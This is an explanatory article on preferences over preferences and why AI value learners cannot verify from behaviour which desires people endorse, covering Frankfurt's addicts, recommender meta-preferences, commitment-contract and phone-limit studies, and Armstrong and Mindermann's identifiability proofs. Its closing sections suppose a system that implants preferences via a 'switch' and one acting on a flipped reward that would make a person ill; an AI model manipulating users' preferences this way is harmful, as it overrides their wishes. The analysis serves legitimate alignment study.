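# Preferences over preferences in AI value learning: why endorsement is hard to verify from outside

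## What are preferences over preferences, and why does value learning need them?

A preference over preferences is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to enjoy exercise or wanting to lose a taste for gambling. Philosophers and economists have written about these preferences since at least the early 1970s. AI researchers took them up later, because many AI systems learn what people want from what they do, and people do many things they wish they didn't want to do.

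A smoker on a four-hour train journey doesn't smoke, because the rules forbid it, but she wants a cigarette for most of the way. She has tried twice to give up and wishes she didn't want one. When the train stops, she smokes on the platform, which matches what she wants but not what she wants to want. Her desire for a cigarette is a first-order preference, a preference about things or outcomes. Her wish to be free of that desire is a second-order preference, or meta-preference. She does not endorse her desire to smoke, where endorsement means a person's approval of one of their own preferences as one to have and act on. An observer who saw her only on the train might take her for a non-smoker, or for a contented smoker if they saw her only on the platform.

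### Frankfurt's addicts

Much of the later work starts from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), in which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. Many animals want things and choose between them, but as far as Frankfurt could see, only humans also want to have or lack particular wants. He wrote about desires, which have one object each, while economists write about preferences, which compare two. The difference matters little here, since a preference can count as a comparison between desires, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Recognising the importance of preference change*.

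A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what it is like to crave the drug. He wants to feel the craving but has no wish to take the drug, and he might sensibly make sure that he couldn't. By contrast, someone might want their desire to concentrate on work to determine what they actually do. Frankfurt called the desire that moves a person to act the person's will, and he called wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. He held that a creature must have second-order volitions to count as a person, and that wishes like the physician's are not enough.

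He then described three addicts with the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with the wish to refrain. He tries everything he can think of to resist, but always gives in. Frankfurt argued that because the addict has taken a side, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own, even though the craving is one of his desires.

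The wanton addict has no such attitude to his own desires. Frankfurt called any agent without second-order volitions a "wanton", and he included all non-human animals that have desires, all very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton need not be stupid or impulsive. The addict may plan carefully how to get the drug, and he may even want to abstain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

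The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt argues that his will is not free, because the craving would make him take the drug whether or not he approved of it. But he still takes the drug freely, because he wants the craving to move him.

On Frankfurt's account, a second-order volition need not express a moral judgement or involve a struggle, and a person may form one capriciously. Some people are kind without effort and want to be so, and an observer may find hardly any evidence that they approve of their own kindness. A person can also ask whether they want the second-order volition they have, then ask the same about the answer, and so on. Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to this series, but thought that a decisive commitment ends it, because someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to work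 has settled the higher questions too. Gary Watson later objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire competing with the others.

Within a few years, decision theory and economics had similar proposals. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1974 that preferences among preferences could model the unwilling addict, who prefers the drug and prefers not to have that preference. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen argued that economists expected far too much of a single ranking of options. In a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he wrote that this one ranking was supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe their actual choices. He thought a person with no use for those distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". To describe people who act out of commitment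 and not self-interest, he argued, economists need a richer structure that includes meta-rankings, which rank the rankings themselves.

*Preference over preferences*, a more recent economic model, interprets preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. That suits economists, who mostly have behaviour to work with, but it leaves out part of what Frankfurt described. His physician would like to have the craving but has no wish to behave like someone who has it.

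### Guilty pleasures and wished-for tastes

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, applied the idea to recommender systems, the software that selects which films, songs or posts a user sees. Their table combines whether a person likes or dislikes a thing with whether they like or dislike having that attitude. The cell names and the examples in the bottom row are theirs.

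| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having that attitude** | Righteous pleasure: a listener enjoys opera and is glad of it | Righteous hatred: a viewer can't stand cruel jokes and is glad of it |
| **Dislikes having that attitude** | Guilty pleasure: a viewer enjoys a film and wishes they didn't | Guilty hatred: someone dislikes exercise and dislikes that about themselves |

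Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a guilty pleasure, because he wants the drug but wishes he didn't, and the willing addict has a righteous one, because he approves of wanting it. The wanton doesn't fit in the table, because every cell assumes that a person has some attitude toward their own wants, and he has none. Many ordinary wants are probably like the wanton's. For example, few people have any view on whether they ought to prefer blue pens to black. A system that sorted every want into one of the four cells would attribute endorsements to people who had never made them.

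The table covers a person's view of a preference they have now. Ashton and Franklin separate this from a wish about one's future preferences, which they call a conative preference. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, from a feeling of missing out on a whole cuisine. They concede that the difference seems slight, but a viewer whose taste in television is a guilty pleasure may still be content to keep it. The distinction also shows an easily overlooked way for a recommender to fail people. It can push their tastes in a direction they did not want, but it can also keep their tastes from changing when they want them to, for example by never suggesting mushrooms to someone who would like to like them.

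A preference-change preference is a preference about how one's preferences change. The mushroom-hater might welcome a liking for mushrooms that came from a year of good cooking, but resent the same liking if an advertiser had secretly produced it. Ashton and Franklin contrast self-development, which people generally welcome, with manipulation, in which an outside party deliberately changes someone's preferences without their permission. They propose that recommenders ask for consent. The terminology is not quite settled, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues use "meta-preference" for attitudes to both present and future preferences.

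Information about meta-preferences is useful partly because they may be more stable than first-order preferences. In Ashton and Franklin's example, a fast-food restaurant can change what a person wants to eat right now without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change even that. However, Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. They also doubt that calm reflection is a neutral test of what someone really wants, since some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. People have meta-preferences about whether to trust reflection in this way, so choosing it as the test favors some of those meta-preferences over others.

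### How a machine learns what people want

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. Researchers pursue it because nobody knows how to write those wants down. Petersen (2020) argues in *Machines learning values* that human values are too complex to program explicitly; philosophers don't agree on how to paraphrase happiness in other abstract words, let alone in code. Petersen borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which designers give a machine the goal of realising the values that someone has described in an envelope. The goal stays fixed, but the machine's estimate of what the envelope contains changes as evidence about the writer comes in.

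A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic form, in which the designer treats the person as an expert whose policy is optimal for some unknown reward function. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so designers need a further criterion to choose one.

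Nobody behaves optimally all the time. Many methods therefore assume something weaker, that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Researchers call such a person "noisily rational", and a common formula for the probability that the person chooses option *a* is

P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b))

Here R(a) is the reward of *a*, the sum runs over every available option *b* (including *a*), and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, mistakes become rare. Suppose smoking has a reward of 2 and refraining has a reward of 1. With β = 1, the probability of smoking is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 7.39 / 10.11, about 73%. With β = 3, it rises to about 95%.

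A value learner does this calculation in reverse, from choices to rewards. If someone smokes on 95 evenings out of 100, and the designer has set β to 1, the reward of smoking must exceed that of refraining by the natural logarithm of 95/5, or about 2.9.

Training on human ratings relies on the same assumption but uses different evidence. A person compares two chatbot answers and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number, so that the formula assigns high probability to people's picks. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. A rating is usually more considered than a click, but it still records a preference for one answer over another, and nobody has asked whether the rater approves of that preference.

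Commercial recommenders rely even more heavily on behaviour. Franklin and colleagues report that systems using people's own ratings of content have lost favour because they predict behaviour less well. By that standard, a guilty pleasure counts as much as a preference the user endorses, because it predicts clicks just as reliably.

### The unwilling addict, read through one layer

Suppose a learner of this kind receives the unwilling addict's record. Each evening he can take the drug or refrain, and he takes it. Whenever β is above zero, the formula gives the higher number to the option a person chooses more often. Noise can explain only the rarer choice as a slip, and his rarer choice is abstaining. The learner must therefore represent him as valuing the drug highly. It would assign the same number to the willing addict and the wanton if they had the same record. The three men differ in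 what attitude, if any, they have to the craving, but the reward function represents only how much they value the drug. An assistant acting on that number would keep the drug in stock, which the willing addict would welcome but the unwilling addict would not.

Adding more numbers of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a reward with one component for each value, and describe a person by the weights they put on each. This helps when people differ in what they care about, but weights fitted to the addict's evening choices would still favour whatever value the drug serves. A designer could instead let outcomes include facts about what the person wants, so that "taking the drug while wishing not to crave it" gets its own number, but the evening choices alone would not determine what that number should be.

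A fuller record of the unwilling addict's behavior would show some of his struggle, such as an appointment at a clinic or a supply flushed away. A one-layer learner would treat these acts only as evidence of other wants, competing with his want for the drug by strength. It would represent him as wanting the drug at night and the clinic in the morning, but it would not represent his wish that he didn't want the drug.

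Some economists would deny that there is any mistake here. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) describe the behaviourist view that long dominated the debate, which treats talk of preferences as shorthand for behaviour. In one version, a person strictly prefers one option to another if and only if they never choose the other when both are available. By that definition, the unwilling addict prefers the drug, and there is no further fact about his preferences for a learner to miss. Strohmaier and Messerli instead treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. Endorsement requires a view of that sort, because people can disapprove of a want only if the want is more than the choice itself.

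### What it means to verify from outside

Verifying endorsement from outside means deciding whether a want is endorsed, disowned or implanted, using only evidence available to an observer. A want is endorsed if the person approves of having it and acting on it, and disowned if they have it against their own wishes. It is implanted if another person or system deliberately produced it. An implanted want can be either endorsed or disowned. In a footnote, for example, Frankfurt considered a willing addict whose addiction someone else had deliberately caused, and who would still approve of his craving.

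An observer can't see the approval directly and has to infer it from what the person chooses, what they say, and what can be found out about how the want arose. Even a plain statement may not settle the matter. *Stanovich on CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the work of the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich, describes a smoker who would prefer to prefer not to smoke, and asks how to tell that preference from a belief that it is good to think smoking is bad. A smoker with only the belief could give the same survey answer as one who badly wants the craving gone.

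## Can a person's choices show which of their desires they endorse?

Some choices limit what a person can choose later, such as flushing away a supply of a drug or picking a restaurant that serves nothing they would regret. People restrict themselves like this, and sometimes pay to do it, even though in principle they could keep every option open and still pick the one they wanted. Someone content to act on a desire would have no reason to pay for protection against it. Such choices are therefore the best case for inferring endorsement from behaviour. They are also harder to fake than a survey answer, which requires no sacrifice.

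### Paying for a shorter menu

In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Gul and Pesendorfer built an economic model around such choices. In the morning, when their decision-maker isn't hungry, she chooses a lunch menu, for instance by picking a restaurant. At lunchtime she chooses a meal from it. When she chooses the menu, she prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger by noon.

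A person who feels no temptation judges a menu by its best item, so adding a hamburger can never make the menu worse. For Gul and Pesendorfer's decision-maker it can. They proved that if her ranking of menus meets four conditions, the value she puts on a menu *A* is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima are taken over the meals on the menu. u(x) is how good meal x is when it is the only one available, and v(x) is how tempting it is. At lunchtime she picks the meal with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between the two rankings. Her cost of self-control is the gap in v between the most tempting meal on the menu and the meal she picks.

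Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 6 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and a menu with only the hamburger is worth 6 + 3 − 3 = 6. If both are on the menu, she orders the vegetarian dish at lunchtime, because 10 + 0 is more than 6 + 3, but having to resist the hamburger reduces the menu's value to 10 − 3 = 7. If these numbers are dollars, she would pay up to $3 in the morning to have the hamburger taken off the menu, even though she wouldn't have ordered it.

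If the hamburger's temptation rises to 5, it scores 11 at lunchtime against 10 for the vegetarian dish, so she gives in. The menu with both is then worth 11 − 5 = 6, the same as the hamburger alone, and she would pay up to $4 for the menu with only the vegetarian dish. In general, she prefers a menu with only *x* to a menu with *x* and *y* exactly when *y* is both worse by her morning ranking (u(y) < u(x)) and more tempting (v(y) > v(x)).

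Her lunches alone would mislead an observer in both cases, as with the smoker on the train, but her morning choice shows the conflict.

That morning choice is probably as close as behaviour comes to Frankfurt's second-order volition, since she arranges for one of her desires to determine what she eats. But u only ranks the meals as she sees them in advance, and people can bind themselves against desires they approve of. A miser might leave his wallet at home so that he can't give money to beggars. The model would treat his generosity as the temptation, even if, when he is honest with himself, he thinks it is the best thing about him.

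Whether a person is better off with the shorter menu depends on how one interprets her choice of it. Robert Strotz explained such choices in 1955 by supposing that a person's preferences change between morning and noon. On his account, removing the hamburger isn't a clear improvement, because it leaves her worse off by her noon preferences. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) contrasts this with Gul and Pesendorfer's account, in which her preferences never change and she is simply better off without the hamburger. When the temptation is too strong to resist, the two accounts predict the same behaviour. A system deciding whether to hide the hamburger would have to pick one of them, but it could not tell from her choices which one is right.

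The formula also excludes some ordinary kinds of temptation. One of the four conditions, set betweenness, requires that if a person likes menu *A* at least as much as menu *B*, they rank the combined menu no higher than *A* and no lower than *B*. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that this fails if temptations add up. For example, a dieter might find a menu of salad, chips and cake worse than either salad and chips or salad and cake. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the condition rules out plausible forms of temptation that may matter in applications, and propose alternatives.

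### The doughnut shop and the vegetarian café

Value learners rarely have data on how people choose menus. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, looked for signs of the same conflict in the routes people take. A learner that allows only for random noise infers the wrong preferences for people like the unwilling addict, so they included specific biases in their model of the person and inferred the biases and preferences together.

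In the simulation, people walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One branch is slightly closer to the starting point, and the other is beside the shortest route to the café.

The people in the model discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where *k* sets how impatient they are. This makes them change their minds as rewards get closer. If *k* = 1 and each step is a day, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

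The same thing can happen on the way to lunch. Suppose *k* = 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a café meal is worth 12. The doughnut shop's branch on her route is six steps from the start, and the café is nine. At the start, the doughnut counts for 6/7 ≈ 0.86 and the café meal for 12/10 = 1.2, so she sets off for the café. When she is one step from the doughnut shop and four from the café, the doughnut counts for 6/2 = 3 and the café meal for 12/5 = 2.4, so she goes in and eats a doughnut.

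Evans and colleagues call this walker Alice. She is a naive planner, who assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is a sophisticated planner, who predicts her own change of mind, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. If her detour adds one step, the café meal is worth 12/11, or about 1.09, to her at the start. This is more than the 0.86 she can expect from the direct route, on which she would end up eating a doughnut.

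The learner works backwards from a route by considering many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, impatience, random noise and type of planning. It calculates how likely each of them would be to walk the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into probabilities. Alice's route is informative because she passed up a nearer branch of the doughnut shop, where she should have gone if doughnuts were simply her favourite. If her beliefs are accurate and the branches are identical, either her behaviour is very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut.

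The method can infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. Evans and colleagues applied it to three trips by one person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café by Beth's detour. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and this rose when they assigned high noise a lower prior probability. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

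To compare the method with human judgment, they then showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% of whom said that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority that agrees with their model, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The two numbers also measure different things, since the 54% is a share of people and the model's figure is a degree of confidence. The comparison mostly shows that people's judgments and the model's inference are similarly uncertain given this evidence.

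Two other experiments gave clearer results about how people explain such routes. In one, 120 people saw earlier trips suggesting that the walker liked the café best, then rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's route. They rated yielding to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the other, people saw no earlier trips and didn't know whether the walker was well informed. They suggested temptation less often than a false belief, such as thinking that the closed noodle shop was open, or an ordinary preference for one doughnut branch. The model also ranked those explanations above temptation.

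Alice is fictional, so nobody in these experiments could ask her what she endorsed. Human judgments were the standard of correctness, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. They also chose to treat Alice's undiscounted preferences as what she prefers. But a person might think that a doughnut when they want one is worth more than a sensible lunch, and regret only having walked so far to get it.

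More data might not resolve the question even for someone who accepts that decision. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that, for several models of this kind, unlimited observations can leave the rewards too ambiguous to work out the right policy under another form of discounting. An assistant would need such a policy to plan Alice's lunches as if she discounted the future at a constant rate.

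### Contracts to exercise more, and less

Some people choose to restrict themselves. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2021) lists 33 studies of commitment contracts, which remove options or impose penalties with no financial upside. On average, 37% of people accepted the penalties and 45% accepted the removal of options. Researchers have often taken such figures as proof that people know about their self-control problems and want help.

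Carrera and colleagues tested that interpretation on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They offered each member a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member went to the gym on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the only apparent reason to choose it is the pressure to exercise. Then they offered a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member went on 11 days or fewer. Some members got the same pairs of offers with thresholds of 8 and 16 days.

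| Threshold | Took the "more visits" contract | Took the "fewer visits" contract | Took "fewer visits", among those who took "more visits" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 days | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 days | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Nearly half of the people who would take a contract that risks $80 to make themselves exercise more would also take one that risks $80 to make themselves exercise less. No consistent wish about exercise explains both choices. People who took one contract were more likely than average to take the other, whereas they would be expected to be less likely if the two contracts appealed to people with opposite aims.

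Carrera and colleagues suggest that many members misjudged what the contracts were worth, and that others felt pressure to accept or liked saying yes to offers. Random mistakes alone can produce a lot of false demand. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, about 14% will take it, most of them by mistake. Confusion between the two offers doesn't seem to explain the result. The more often members expected to go, the more likely they thought they were to succeed under the first contract and the less likely under the second, and excluding everyone who failed an attention or comprehension check barely changed the numbers.

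A second test was even less favourable to the usual interpretation. Members had forecast an average of 11.5 visits over the four weeks without any incentive, but those who received no incentive averaged 7.2. Carrera and colleagues showed a random half of the members a graph of their past visits, and in later waves also told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. The version with this added information made forecasts more realistic and reduced take-up of the "more visits" contracts by about 8 percentage points. If people took up contracts because they knew their own weakness, more self-knowledge should have raised take-up. Some members seem to have signed because they were too confident of reaching the target, and 35% of those who took a "more visits" contract missed it.

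The contracts did change behaviour. In the last wave, some members received the 12-visit incentive at random, whether or not they had wanted the contract. It added about 3.5 visits for those who had wanted it and about 4 for those who hadn't. Still, Carrera and colleagues estimate that taking the 12-visit contract left people $18.69 worse off on average, judged by their long-run preferences.

The members may still have cared about exercise. The researchers also asked what people would pay for a small reward per visit. At $1 a visit, members expected to make 12.92 visits but valued the reward at $18.30 on average, $5.38 more than they expected to earn. The extra is what they would pay to have their future selves pushed to the gym. By a more cautious calculation that leaves out the $1 reward, they valued each additional visit at $1.78. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average like this,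 unlike in a yes-or-no choice. But they don't cancel out in one person's estimate, and a third of the individual estimates were negative. The average therefore doesn't show whether a particular member wants the push, which an AI system serving that member would need to know.

The study covered one gym with highly educated members, and the money at stake was the researchers'. Carrera and colleagues accept that larger stakes or other contracts might give clearer results. They cite a study of data-entry workers in which take-up of the contracts began to correlate with workers' self-control problems only after the workers had repeated experience with the contracts.

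### Time limits on phones

A larger experiment gave people that kind of experience. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits for each of their apps, though nobody was paid to do so. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could get extra time only after a delay, if at all.

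The limits cut use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About 78% of the group still had limits tight enough to restrict their use in the last three weeks, long after the surveys that had prompted people to set them. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues point out that their participants set and kept limits for weeks, while the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. People who used the limits more also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. A separate measure, based on how much people valued being paid to use their phones less, pointed to even larger self-control problems. The limits are therefore much better evidence of a real wish than signing the gym contract. The wish may be quite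 narrow, though, because about 12 of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone, where people had been less likely to set limits.

*Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use in its sample, or 48 minutes a day on average. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. About 42% had said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A platform that cut everyone's use by a third would overrule many people who were content. The estimates predate the spread of short video feeds, which may have changed the kind and amount of unwanted use.

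*Recommended Selves* (2026) cites the phone experiment to argue that the behavioural signals recommenders rely on correlate poorly with users' second-order desires. But a time limit is also a behavioural signal. A recommender could learn from it that a user wants to watch less YouTube, though not which videos the user wishes they hadn't wanted to watch.

### Wishes that leave no commitment

A person has to foresee a temptation before they will act to avoid it. Alice never takes Beth's detour, although she may regret the doughnut just as much. In the phone experiment, people without usage limits repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about 4% on average, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. The gym members misjudged themselves by much more. Carrera and colleagues estimate that members behaved as if later benefits counted for 55% of their value, but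 expected to behave as if those benefits counted for 84%. A system that treated commitment as the sign of a disowned desire would tend to miss such desires in the people who are worst at foreseeing their own temptations.

Even people who expect to be tempted may have good reason not to commit themselves in advance. A gym member might fall ill or have to work late, and then the contract costs them $80 for nothing. In one of Carrera and colleagues' numerical examples, a visit turns out not to be worth making at least a fifth of the time. Nobody in that example who expects to give later benefits at least 80% of their full value would want a contract, however much they would like to exercise more.

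Others have no suitable commitment device. Allcott and colleagues studied only Android users because outside developers could not build the same limits for iPhones, so iPhone owners who would have paid for strict limits left no record of it. The unwilling addict may also leave no record if every clinic is full or he can break every lock he can buy. A person who wishes they liked mushrooms has nothing to restrict, because taking options away would not remove the dislike.

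A lack of commitment is also weak evidence of approval. Neither Frankfurt's willing addict nor his wanton would pay to keep the drug out of reach, and an unwilling addict who has given up trying to resist might not either. An observer who finds no commitment can't tell which of the three he is looking at.

A commitment may express someone else's wish. The phone surveys helped people set limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues think the limits would have had less effect without that guidance. The guidance might have helped people act on a wish they already had, or it might have led them to adopt the one they thought was expected of them. Outside a study, the pressure can be stronger and harder to see. Carrera and colleagues note that researchers studying savings accounts have suggested other reasons for committing, including conflict within households and the wish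 to keep money away from friends and relatives. The bank's records would look the same whether a woman locked up her savings because she didn't trust herself with them or because her husband insisted.

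## Why does the same behaviour fit several accounts of what a person endorses?

The bank could find out more about the locked savings account by asking who filled in the form or what the couple say at home. More evidence would often settle a case like that, but some ambiguity would remain even if an observer knew what a person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this for first-order preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and their argument extends easily to endorsement.

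### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. One is a reward function *R*, with values between −1 and 1. The other is a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. If the person's policy is π, then

p(R) = π

Any planner-reward pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation is compatible with the policy, meaning that it correctly predicts everything the person does. The observer has to find the right pair. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so watching for longer would teach the observer nothing.

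Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π for the chosen R.

Suppose someone always takes cake when she could have an apple. She may love cake and choose well. She may also prefer apples but have a planner (the process that turns her preferences into choices) that takes cake regardless, or she may dislike both. Any planner that can produce her behaviour at all will produce it for some reward function. An observer who assumes that she picks what she likes best will conclude that she prefers cake, while one who assumes that she picks what she likes least will conclude that she prefers apples. Both assumptions fit her behaviour, so observing it can't settle which is right.

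Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but this ambiguity is worse than the kinds researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither the person's behaviour nor their ranking of the options, so it does no harm. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch someone who always chooses optimally in enough different environments, but this one remains because a person can make systematic mistakes in all of them.

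Most methods avoid the problem by assuming a planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that infer preferences from sequences of choices, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both assume that people maximise expected reward. This assumption can be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Assuming that people choose sensibly probably does little harm there, because few people feel conflicted about which road to take. The assumption is much riskier for smoking, since people may smoke while wishing they didn't want to.

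A system that assumed nothing about the planner couldn't even be sure of avoiding high regret. Regret is the gap, under a given reward function, between the most reward the system could have obtained and what it did obtain. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. The system can't rule out that reward function, because without assumptions about the planner, every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

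### Why simpler explanations don't help

A planner that ignores what the person wants seems like a contrived explanation of their behaviour. Scientists usually exclude such explanations by preferring simpler hypotheses, a principle known as Occam's razor, but Armstrong and Mindermann claim that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

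They then construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit the policy perfectly but say nothing useful about the person. For the cake eater, they look like this:

| Pair | Reward of cake | Reward of apple | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake whatever the rewards are |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower immediate reward |

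The first pair describes a person who wants nothing and acts purely out of habit. In the second, R_π gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, so the person wants to do exactly what she does. This seems sensible for one snack but not for a whole life, because she could never make a mistake. Smoking on the platform, flushing the cigarettes away and oversleeping on the day of an exam would all get a reward of 1. In the third pair, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

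All three degenerate pairs are simple for the same reason. A program that produces the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each of them is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, so favouring short programs can't rank it much lower.

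A fourth pair is more worrying because it is not degenerate. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose someone values her health but sometimes neglects it. Her behaviour also fits the opposite account, in which she wants to be ill but usually acts against that wish. The opposite account reverses both her preference and how she acts on it. This adds only two minus signs to the program that describes her, so the two accounts are about equally simple. But a system that acted on the opposite account would try to make her ill.

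Occam's razor still fails if the measure of complexity also counts the time a program takes to run. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that the first degenerate pair remains among the simplest under this measure, and so do the other two if the planner can read the code of the reward function.

They prove that the four pairs fit the policy. They also prove the results about simplicity, but those results depend on using a programming language in which the steps above are short. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair takes a million lines. There is no generally accepted way to decide which languages are reasonable, though it would be odd to defend Occam's razor by building the answer into the language.

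Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only informally, that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about rationality, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that such a pair must quantify every bias. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and between people, and sometimes change with the order of the questions. Despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

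These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complex, but the claim requires it to be more complex than other pairs. Any program that reproduces a whole person's behaviour must be very long, and the shortest one might work by representing her actual wants and biases. If so, the reasonable pair would be as simple as any other. Similarly, physicists could in principle describe the universe with a law that lists everything that happens, yet most still rely on simplicity to find better laws. This is a fair objection to the informal part of the argument, but simplicity still can't distinguish the right pair from the flipped one, which is always about as simple.

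### A switch that changes what someone does

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same notation to manipulation in another appendix. They imagine a system with a switch. If the system leaves the switch off, a person follows her ordinary policy. If it turns the switch on, she does whatever best satisfies an implanted reward function. The switch could stand for anything from a manipulative advertisement to coercive brain surgery. Her full policy covers both positions, so an observer who knows that policy can tell what she would do with and without the interference.

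Suppose she can spend her evening reading or playing a slot-machine game on her phone. Her original reward function assigns 1 to reading and 0.2 to the game, while the implanted one assigns 0 to reading and 1 to the game. She reads when the switch is off and plays when it is on.

Two planners might explain this. A rational planner always picks the option with the highest reward. An overridden planner does so only while the switch is off, and plays the game whenever it is on, whatever she wants. There are also two candidates for what she wants. One is the original reward function, in force throughout. The other, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "twisted", is the original one while the switch is off and the implanted one while it is on. Three of the four combinations fit everything she does:

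| Planner | Reward function | What happened to her | Regret of turning the switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Twisted | She now wants the game, and plays because she wants to | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Overridden | Twisted | The switch took over her planning, but happens to make her do what she now wants | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Overridden | Original | She still wants to read, and the switch makes her play | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

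The remaining combination, a rational planner with the original reward function, wrongly predicts that she would read even with the switch on, so the evidence rules it out. But the evidence doesn't establish whether she has come to love the game or the system has overridden her wishes.

The last column follows Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, in which a system's action overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret by that function. In the third row, she loses 0.8 when the switch is turned on, which counts as an override, while in the first row she loses nothing. We can therefore use regret to identify an override only after deciding which pair is correct, which was the original question.

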